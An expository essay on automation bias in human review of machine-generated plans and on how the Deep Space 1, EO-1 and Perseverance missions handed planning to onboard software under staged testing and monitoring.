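The drivers who corrected Claude's route for Perseverance had pictures that showed them what to change. Other reviewers may know enough to reject a plan but fail to use that knowledge because they are looking at a finished plan and their attention is on other things. Mission records rarely show when this happens, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. In an experiment, researchers can show a poor plan to some people and not to others, and count how many in each group choose it.

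### Automation bias and justified reliance

A reviewer who accepts nearly every proposal does not necessarily have automation bias, the tendency to accept proposals without enough independent checking. If a planner produces sound plans 95% of the time, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the bad plans but rejects 10% of the good ones would make the right decision 89.5% of the time. Someone who approved every plan unread would be right 95% of the time.

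Careful review can still be worthwhile. Out of 100 plans, a reviewer who reads nothing approves five bad ones, while a careful reviewer approves only one but rejects between nine and ten good ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, careful review is therefore better if approving a bad plan is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. For a rover or an air strike, the ratio is far higher.

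How much checking is enough depends on how reliable the planner is and how serious a mistake would be. Reviewers may accept most plans because the plans are good, which may also be why the officers edited CADET's matrices only lightly. To detect bias, an experiment needs at least one poor proposal and, ideally, a second group that works on the same problem without seeing the proposal.

### Airline pilots and a poor route

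Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had both. Their 30 participants were pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. They all worked through the same four cases, but with one of three versions of a planning tool, ten pilots to each version:

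- **Drawing only.** The pilot clicked from one waypoint to the next, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program found the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic proposal.** The pilot had all these tools, but the program also proposed a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

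The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in the second and fourth cases, went round the storm on the same side as that route.

| Flight | What the computer proposed | Drawing only | Routes on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | A route passing close to the north of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A route north of a storm, with a tailwind | 6 | 9 | 10 |
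| Cheyenne to San Antonio | A poor route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A slightly shorter route north of a storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's help was useful on the flight from Oakland. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds.

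On the flight from Cheyenne, the program recommended a bad route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The route ran east between two large thunderstorms that could have merged, and a route to the west was clearly better. Four of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who only drew their own routes.

That difference is suggestive but could easily be luck. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would still appear about 30% of the time, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need about 32 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The flight from Portland provides much stronger evidence, because a difference as large as the one observed there would arise by chance less than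 once in 200 experiments.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up paper, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and reroute flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for brittle software. On the flight from Cheyenne, this safeguard failed with several experienced pilots, even though they had the weather data and tools to find a better route.

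### How an early proposal narrows the search

The pilots thought aloud while they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning. On the flight from Portland, those who drew a route north of the storm reached a waypoint where they could either turn towards their destination, which took them close to the forecast storm, or continue east before turning. To choose, they zoomed in on the map and saw how narrow the gap was. This led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong, and six of the ten took a wider path.

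Most of the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the map of the whole country and saw that it missed the storm. They had no reason to zoom in on that waypoint, because the program had already made the choice. None of these 20 pilots worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storm, while four of the ten who only drew routes did. This did no harm, because both northern routes were reasonable. But most of the pilots who accepted the computer's route had not considered what would happen if the storm moved.

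On the flight from Cheyenne, most pilots given an automatic proposal still considered alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of those who could only draw routes and three of those who could request them. Several of the nine created a western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then chose the computer's route without examining the weather around it as closely. One later said he would have preferred the western route.

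Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The proposal had become the default, and the pilots looked for a reason to reject the alternative and found one, without comparing the two routes on safety, fuel and time together.

Some pilots who drew their routes by hand also chose poor ones. One pilot who only drew chose the poor eastern route by himself. At each waypoint he picked the next leg that looked best, without comparing the whole eastern and western routes. Another flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The TAPs preferred to build rover plans in small pieces. This probably had a similar benefit, because it made them look at each choice, and a similar risk, because a series of sensible steps can lead to a poor plan.

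The researchers had chosen the Cheyenne flight to test how pilots dealt with an uncertain forecast, but did not notice beforehand that uncertainty also mattered on the flight from Portland. They admit that they made the same mistake as the pilots who had the automatic proposal.

### Redirecting missiles

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied whether a program should recommend which Tomahawk cruise missile to send to a new target. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight, and expected that up to 128 might be launched in one strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose a missile quickly.

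Seventy engineering undergraduates received about an hour and a half of training and took a quiz, which 64 passed. Each of the 64 then solved two problems using a printed table of missiles and targets. For one problem, the table also had circles that ranked three candidate missiles by how well they suited a new target. The ranking accounted for flight time, priorities and how long each missile could loiter. Half the students also received intelligence that the ranking could not account for and that made its first choice wrong.

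The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and a wrong ranking did not slow them down. Across all the problems, the ranking made no significant difference to how often they were right. But students with a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than students with a correct one.

This result fits automation bias but does not prove it. The students with the wrong ranking also had to consider an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how students did on that problem without a ranking. They also used a statistical test designed for pairs of answers from the same people, although each student saw only one ranking. They acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect.

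In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display should show the state of the aircraft instead of recommending an action, unless its advice is perfectly reliable.

Cummings and Guerlain made a similar choice for their next prototype. The program would find all the missiles able to reach the new target, since checking fuel and warheads for 128 missiles would overwhelm an operator. It would not recommend a particular missile until the researchers knew more about how operators chose among them.

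### When frequent review makes results worse

Those experiments gave people one decision at a time. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested what happens when new plans keep arriving. In a simulation, one operator supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, followed them and attacked hostile ones. A scheduling program kept working out which vehicle should do what. When it had a better schedule, a button lit up and a sound prompted the operator to compare it with the current one. The operator could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to modify it.

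Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that the prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At those intervals, a 15-minute session like those in their own experiment would include about 30, 20 or seven prompts. The operator also had to identify targets in pictures, answer messages and approve every weapon launch.

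More frequent prompts raised the operators' workload and worsened the results. At least a third of the operators ignored the timing of the prompts, and about 35% said the planner frustrated them. Operators who ignored the prompts and requested new schedules in rapid succession increased their own workload and used the vehicles less effectively than those who followed the program's timing.

This may be partly because of who the cooperative operators were. People were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the prompts, and those who played video games tended to cooperate more. They may also have been better at the task for other reasons.

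Clare and colleagues then let 29 people set the interval between prompts, anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They changed the setting in 54 of the 87 sessions, but usually kept it fairly close to the starting interval. In the sessions that started at 30 seconds, they found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time. They destroyed the most hostile targets in the sessions that started at 45 seconds.

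How often operators actually looked at a new schedule, on average, did not differ significantly between the three starting points. The interruptions may therefore have done more harm than the reviewing. Being able to adjust the prompts did help in one respect, because workload had differed between sessions in the earlier experiment and no longer did.

Both experiments show the burden of reviewing schedules, but neither measured whether operators noticed a bad one. In a fast-moving task, asking for approval more often can use up attention a person needs for other work, such as the weapon launches in this simulation.

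### Approving plans made by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people worked with such an agent on six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, arranging a television repair and booking flights. The agent used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and acted only in a simulation. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

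The experiment varied how much control participants had over the plan and its execution. Some could edit the plan, while others had to use it as written. During execution, some checked each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, comment on it or choose a different one. For the others, the agent carried out the whole plan automatically. The four combinations let the researchers separate the effect of reviewing a plan from that of supervising its execution.

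People could improve the results by repairing flawed plans or by stopping wrong actions, but on some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Being involved also increased their mental effort and reduced their confidence in their decisions.

Involvement also did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each person said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and the researchers compared the answer with an expert's rating of the plan from 1 to 5. An answer counted as well calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. People could trust plausible-sounding plans even when the plans were wrong, although the researchers had expected those who edited a plan to become more critical of it, as programmers do when they look for bugs.

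The measure is strict because anyone who trusted a plan rated 4 counted as mistaken, even though such a plan met all the task's requirements and had just a missing or incorrect detail. Some flaws came from the agent's format, which allowed only one action per step. If a step contained two, the agent might drop one. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial, whereas someone reviewing a payment in ordinary life would mainly need to know the right amount and account.

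GPT-3.5-turbo is also much weaker than the models of late 2026. A stronger agent should make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot in a well-written plan. The experiment can't predict how often people would miss them.

### Alternatives to a single proposal

One alternative is critiquing, in which the person makes a plan and the program comments on it. Stephanie Guerlain, who later worked on the missile study, wrote in 1995 about using this approach with brittle expert systems. It is appealing because the person has to study the problem before seeing the program's comments. On the flight from Oakland, a critiquing program could have alerted the pilots who went south to the headwind and the extra fuel, without drawing a route for them.

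A critic can still mislead if it has the same gaps as the planner. On the flight from Cheyenne, a critic with the planner's default settings would have objected to the better western route because of its turbulence. It would have accepted the eastern route because the storms were forecast to stay just far enough away. A pilot who had drawn the western route would at least have had their own reasons to weigh against the objection. None of the experiments described here tested a critic.

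Layton and colleagues suggest showing several options, such as the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would then have to examine the weather to choose between them. But Layton and colleagues warn that people may consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. In the missile experiment, the students saw three candidates, but the circles showed which one the program ranked highest, and the students still made more mistakes when the program was wrong. A tool that ranks its options may have much the same effect as a tool that proposes only its top choice.

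The reviewer could also make a plan before seeing the machine's. The pilots who only drew their own routes come closest to this, and just one of the ten chose the poor route from Cheyenne. But they never received a proposal afterwards, and their routes often used more fuel. A tool could let the pilot draw a route and then show the computer's for comparison. The pilot would already have looked at the difficult waypoints, and the computer's route could still save fuel. This would take longer, so it would suit a rover team with hours to plan better than an operator redirecting a missile.

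Operators could also be allowed to change the planner's objectives. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planners for unmanned vehicles typically use only the variables their designers identified, each with a fixed weight. An operator who could raise the weight on tracking targets would not have to correct every schedule that neglected tracking. But changing the weights does not add a missing variable, such as the chance that a forecast is wrong.

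Layton and colleagues also suggest warning the pilot about a route that passes too close to a developing storm, or withholding that route. They add that a second person could help, such as a flight crew member reviewing the dispatcher's route. A warning can be written only for a danger that someone has foreseen, but a second person might notice an unforeseen one, provided they did not start from the same proposal and fixate on it too.

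### Students, experts and short tasks

In the workshop papers edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens advise that results carry over best to similar tasks and to people with similar expertise. They also quote researchers in a related field who set out to show only that "some people can guide search, not that most people can". Such a demonstration, even if successful, is weak evidence of how an ordinary operator would perform on a normal shift.

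Students were a reasonable choice for the missile study because nobody yet had experience redirecting these missiles. But they are poor substitutes for a TAP or an air tasking officer, who would know many of the conditions a planner leaves out.

Among the airline pilots, though, Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between flying experience and performance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

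Experiments with trained staff tend to be small. The Fort Leavenworth trial of CADET had only eight officers. In *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, Strenzke (2019) tested a mixed-initiative planner with eight German Army aviators, who flew simulated helicopter missions with and without its help. They found its advice more useful than hindering. With so few people, Strenzke relied mainly on their opinions, which can show whether aviators would accept the planner but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

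Short experiments also contain a far higher share of poor proposals than normal work does. One of the four proposals in the pilots' experiment was poor, as were half the rankings in the missile study and half the plans in the study by He and colleagues. An operator who has approved 200 sound plans in a row has more reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may check it less carefully than a student who has just started using the tool. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate how many faults people miss in daily use.

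In other respects, the experiments may overestimate how often a mission team would accept a poor plan. Participants worked alone and no spacecraft was at risk, whereas a TAP had to defend the plan to colleagues who knew the instruments. In one experiment 40% of pilots accepted a poor route, but that figure is not an estimate of the rate for mission teams. The way the pilots came to accept it is more likely to apply to mission teams, because a team can also reject an alternative for a single fault and return to the plan it saw first.

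## From approving each plan to approving an onboard planner

An onboard planner makes or revises a plan after the last contact with the spacecraft, so nobody on Earth can inspect the plan before the spacecraft acts on it. People can still approve the goals, the priorities, the limits and the planner itself, but they learn what the spacecraft did from the data it sends back. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a transfer of part of the ground's command authority to the spacecraft.

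The spacecraft has information that its operators can only predict, such as how warm a motor is, how much charge the battery holds and when the last activity ended. But a planner that responds to such details can produce far more plans than anyone can test in advance.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for two periods in May 1999, about 48 hours in all. It consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. Engineers gave it goals, such as taking navigation pictures and running the ion engine, and the planner worked out the turns, pictures and periods of thrust. The ordinary flight software stayed in place underneath, and ground controllers could switch Remote Agent off.

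Engineers had judged the planner beforehand from its test plans, with the help of the automatic plan checker. Chien reports that they tested the executive with SPIN, a program that searches through the orders in which parallel processes can run, and found several bugs that depended on timing.

A fault of the same kind appeared in flight. On 18 May engineers noticed that the ion engine was still thrusting after the plan called for it to stop. One process in the executive had checked for an event, found that it had not happened yet, and begun to wait for it. The event occurred between the check and the wait, so the process was waiting for a signal that had already passed, and the executive deadlocked.

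The ground team stopped Remote Agent and returned the spacecraft to its usual software. The engineers found the cause, judged it unlikely to recur, and chose to run Remote Agent again without repairing the code. On 21 May they ran a shorter scenario of about six hours, which met the remaining objectives. Specialists also isolated the fault in a simplified Java version of the code.

The plan was correct, but the program that carried it out had a fault, which someone approving the plan line by line would have missed.

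### The Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft, software that NASA tested on its Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003, lasted much longer. It included CASPER, an onboard planner, and programs that analysed images in orbit. If an image showed something interesting, such as a volcanic eruption, CASPER could change the plan so that the satellite would take another image. Planning on the ground would have delayed that decision until the satellite had sent the image down and somebody had looked at it.

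The team moved planning from the ground to the spacecraft in phases, testing parts of the software in orbit before relying on all of it. NASA had intended a six-month demonstration. According to Chien, it went so well that the software was the mission's main operations system from 2004 until the mission ended in 2017.

The satellite's operating procedures, planner (CASPER), executive, original flight software and hardware could each enforce a flight rule, so a forbidden activity that got past CASPER could still fail a later check. But engineers had generated some of the executive's checks from CASPER's own model, so a wrong number in that model could have got past both the planner and the executive. The original flight software and the hardware were a more independent defence. Most of the problems in operation were mistakes in the design of the system as a whole, and relatively few were simple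 coding errors.

Operators no longer had to turn each set of observations into detailed commands by hand, so the mission needed less of their time. JPL has put the saving at more than $1 million a year. The mission was also automating work on the ground in those years, so it is harder to tell how much of the saving came from the onboard planner.

Mars rover missions were slower to adopt onboard planners. JPL engineers proposed putting CASPER on Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but the mission approved only the accompanying software for choosing targets. Curiosity's designers considered an onboard scheduler but left it out. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history as background to Perseverance, the first Mars rover to use an onboard planner for its daily work.

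### What Perseverance's operators approve

Until 5 October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence that started each block of activities at a fixed time. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a set of observations starts at 11:54 and should take 53 minutes, and a drive starts at 13:12. If everything goes as predicted, the observations end at 12:47 and the rover waits 25 minutes before it drives.

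Operators left gaps between activities because one that ran long could otherwise collide with the next. They usually allowed too much time. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that a study of Curiosity found activities took, on average, 28% less time than predicted.

The On Board Planner works from a plan file instead. In the same example, the file gives the observations a window from 11:30 to 13:30 and specifies that the mast and camera must be warm. The drive has to start after the observations, needs warm motors, and must not overlap with a radio pass. The file also gives each activity's priority, expected duration and power, and cutoff time. Operators set the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge it must still hold when the next plan takes over. They can mark an activity as optional, so the rover does it only if resources allow.

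A reviewer of the plan file has to judge whether every time in the window would be good for a picture, whereas the old sequence had only one time to check, 11:54. If a cliff's shadow will spoil the picture after 13:00 and nobody has shortened the window, the rover may take it at 13:10 without breaking any rule. Scientists can narrow the window to a single start time, but then the rover can't move the picture to make use of a delay or an early finish.

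### When an activity runs short or long

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes two programs that share the work on the rover. The scheduler builds schedules, and the plan controller carries them out and checks on them about once a second. Like Copilot on the ground, the scheduler never revises an earlier choice, which keeps it fast enough for a 133-megahertz processor that it shares with about 90 other tasks. In the first year, it took six seconds on average to build a schedule.

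The plan controller can make small adjustments without a new schedule. If the observations end at 12:40, it can start the drive as soon as the motors are warm. If the motors are colder than predicted, it can extend the heating and delay the drive. If the delay gets too long, it vetoes the drive, and the scheduler looks for another time.

Larger changes lead to a new schedule. The triggers include waking up, a failed or vetoed activity, and one that ends much earlier or later than expected (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The rover also reschedules about once an hour while awake. If observations run long, it can stay awake to finish them and move later activities back, if the time windows and battery allow. If they end early, it can sleep sooner to save energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

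### What the planner may not change

The planner chooses when to start command sequences that people have already written. It can reschedule a drive, but it cannot change the drive's instructions or write new commands. It also does not choose the rover's destination. People still set the waypoints or review them beforehand, as they did for the AI-planned drives of December 2025.

The planner also does not control communication windows. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the same program that handles sleep commands from Earth, which checks that sleep will not interfere with a radio pass. Other software monitors temperature, power and battery charge, and resolves conflicts between activities. Engineers originally built these protections against human command errors, and they added more monitors for the battery and for errors in the plan. A bad schedule is therefore more likely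 to make the mission lose an observation than to damage the rover.

### Reviewing one likely day

The developers first intended to simulate many versions of each day, which they called "the multiverse", to find and prevent bad outcomes before approving the plan. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators now simulate the most likely version, approve the plan, and deal with problems as they arise.

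This is less careless than it sounds because the possible versions of a day usually resemble one another. Most cameras work only in daylight, and instruments that share the mast cannot point in different directions at once. The team also avoids plans that could lead to completely different days, such as one in which the rover drives and another in which it drills a rock. Operators can often tell from the timeline how the day will go, even if two activities swap places.

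The simulator contains parts of the real flight software and reproduces how the rover executes and reschedules a plan. But it uses predicted temperatures and battery charge. The rover reschedules when conditions differ from these predictions, so the simulation is least informative about the days when the planner reschedules most.

Ground tools can protect some plans against likely problems. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of freedom in its start time, heating on a cold morning may take so long that the activity misses its window and the rover drops it. To prevent this, COCPIT adds a placeholder that starts 20 minutes earlier and makes the rover wake up and start heating. The extra heating wastes some energy on a normal day.

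Future missions may need to review more of the possible outcomes. Castano and colleagues propose tools that would simulate a plan many times under varied conditions, group similar results, and show how likely each group is. A reviewer could then see that a key observation fails in, say, one run out of twenty, and ask why. Castano's team tried mock-ups with operators in an exercise about a spacecraft touring Neptune and its moon Triton, and the operators were able to command the spacecraft and interpret its choices. Perseverance's team works under much greater time pressure, and reading hundreds of outcomes every day would use up the time the planner was meant to save.

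### Testing the software instead of the plans

If nobody can approve each plan, trust in the planner has to come from testing it. Tests can cover only a small sample of what it might do. If a sol has ten activities and each may end early, on time or late, there are 59,049 combinations. The team's main simulator runs six times faster than real time, so a single copy would need nearly 28 years to simulate a full sol for each combination.

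Parjan and Gaines report that the team tested one ability at a time, such as whether the rover waits until a drive ends before photographing its new surroundings. The 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements. The team also took plans that Perseverance had already carried out, converted them to the new format, and ran them with the planner in control. The project had hoped to use the planner within 90 days of landing, and the delay gave testers more than a year of real plans to work with.

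The developers also gave up some performance to make the software easier to check. They replaced one calculation with a table of heating times, which helped them prove that the scheduler always finishes. They rejected a method for adjusting how far ahead the rover commits to its schedule because the benefit did not justify the extra complexity and testing. Some features already in the flight software, such as preferred start times, remain switched off because they would take the mission more effort than they are worth.

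Even careful testing leaves faults behind. In the paper on formal methods, Chien cites rates of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's flight software and 0.2 for leading software companies. At those rates, the planner's 45,000 lines would contain between four and nine defects. Gaines counts five anomaly reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's flight software, and in two of these cases the rover lost an activity. One defect can cause several reports or none, but the count is roughly what one would expect from well-tested software, and the other protections kept the consequences small.

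### Handing over control in stages

Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the mission gave the planner control gradually.

| Date | Step | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Tests on a rover on Earth | Observations, then also a drive |
| May to July 2023 | First trial on Mars | Dummy activities for about 30 minutes |
| | Second trial | Dummy activities with heating, sleep and radio passes |
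| | Third trial | A whole sol of real work |
| August 2023 | Rehearsal with the rover on Earth | Realistic plans, made by the usual staff to the usual deadlines |
| October 2023 | First release | Start times, but not the order of activities |
| By May 2024 | Second release | Order, optional activities and longer drives |

The dummy activities moved no part of the rover, so the first two trials could test the planner's control at little risk. They also let engineers check that the software behaved on Mars as it had in simulation. The August rehearsal tested the staff as well, who had to build a plan, run it on the rover on Earth, and use the results to plan the next sol. They fully met every objective except keeping the heating going during the handover from one plan to the next, which they met only partly.

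More than 150 people took a course of over ten hours before the planner entered regular use. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the teams that prepared plans and studied the results. The trainers told scientists that the rover could change an observation's timing but not its content.

The first release kept activities in order, so a reviewer could still recognise the approved plan in what the rover did that day. According to Waldram, the mission relaxed these restrictions after operators had got used to setting constraints and had seen the savings in energy and time. That experience was good evidence for letting the planner reorder activities, but it did not test reordering, which the first release had not allowed.

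The fallback was the old master sequence, and the team wrote down beforehand what might make it switch back. Hazelrig and colleagues list several criteria:

- Planning shifts that stayed at 8 to 8.5 hours for several single-sol plans in a row would prompt a review.
- A weakness in the checking of commands could justify a return.
- So could too many temporary workarounds.
- Any strange behaviour in the heating would probably send the rover back to the old method.

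Much of the list concerned the staff's workload. A planner could be safe on Mars and still fail because people could not prepare its inputs in time.

By September 2025, no problem with the planner had forced the mission back to the old method. The mission still uses that method for special cases, such as recovery from serious faults and solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts communication with Mars. Staff must therefore remember two ways of working, and Waldram warns that switching between them often would be confusing and could cause command errors.

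### Gains in science and energy

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The next day, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

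Earlier figures from JPL make a gain of this size plausible. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities in its plans. The planner also switched the rover off early after each of two failed attempts to collect a rock sample, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) says this let the team try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

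Some observations have improved too. Under the old plans, the rover often heated the SHERLOC instrument beyond its ideal temperature, because the plans had to allow for a colder day than usual. The onboard planner can start heating later and begin the measurement when the instrument is ready. In another case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

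These gains are hard to measure because no identical rover has worked on the same ground under the old system. Any comparison depends on earlier sols or on estimates of what the old system would have done. Most of the detailed figures also come from people who built or introduced the planner. But it is easy to believe that the planner helped, because the old plans left time and energy unused and the rover can measure what is left.

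Operators on Earth have saved less time than the project hoped. The target was a five-hour planning shift, but by January 2025 the average was 6.5 hours. Two months later, Hazelrig and colleagues reported an average of under six hours for single-sol plans. Operators no longer have to set every start time, but they still have to choose the science, write the sequences and set the limits.

### Reviewing what the rover did

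The approved plan is no longer a reliable record of the rover's day. A program therefore uses data from Mars to produce a copy of the plan with the actual times. Engineers use this copy to see what happened and to set up the next simulation.

Engineers can no longer judge the rover's health just by checking that it followed the plan. Castano and colleagues point out that an onboard planner can mask a failing part by working around it. Suppose a heater weakens and needs 40 minutes instead of 30. Under a fixed sequence, the drive might fail and engineers would notice. An onboard planner would start the drive ten minutes later, and the sol would look like a success. Engineers therefore have to compare the actual heating time with the prediction even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

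Operators can also struggle to explain what they see. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's heating calculations include workarounds that users cannot see, so the rover sometimes seems to violate the laws of physics. In March 2025 the mission was still using three power models that did not agree. Experienced operators could recognise and correct ordinary command errors, but the new failures were less familiar and could shake their confidence.

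Between October 2023 and early 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports involved the new system, including its ground tools and procedures. Six of those reports were about activities that failed. Waldram says that far more came from problems caught on the ground, some of them in the simulation that operators run before approving a plan.
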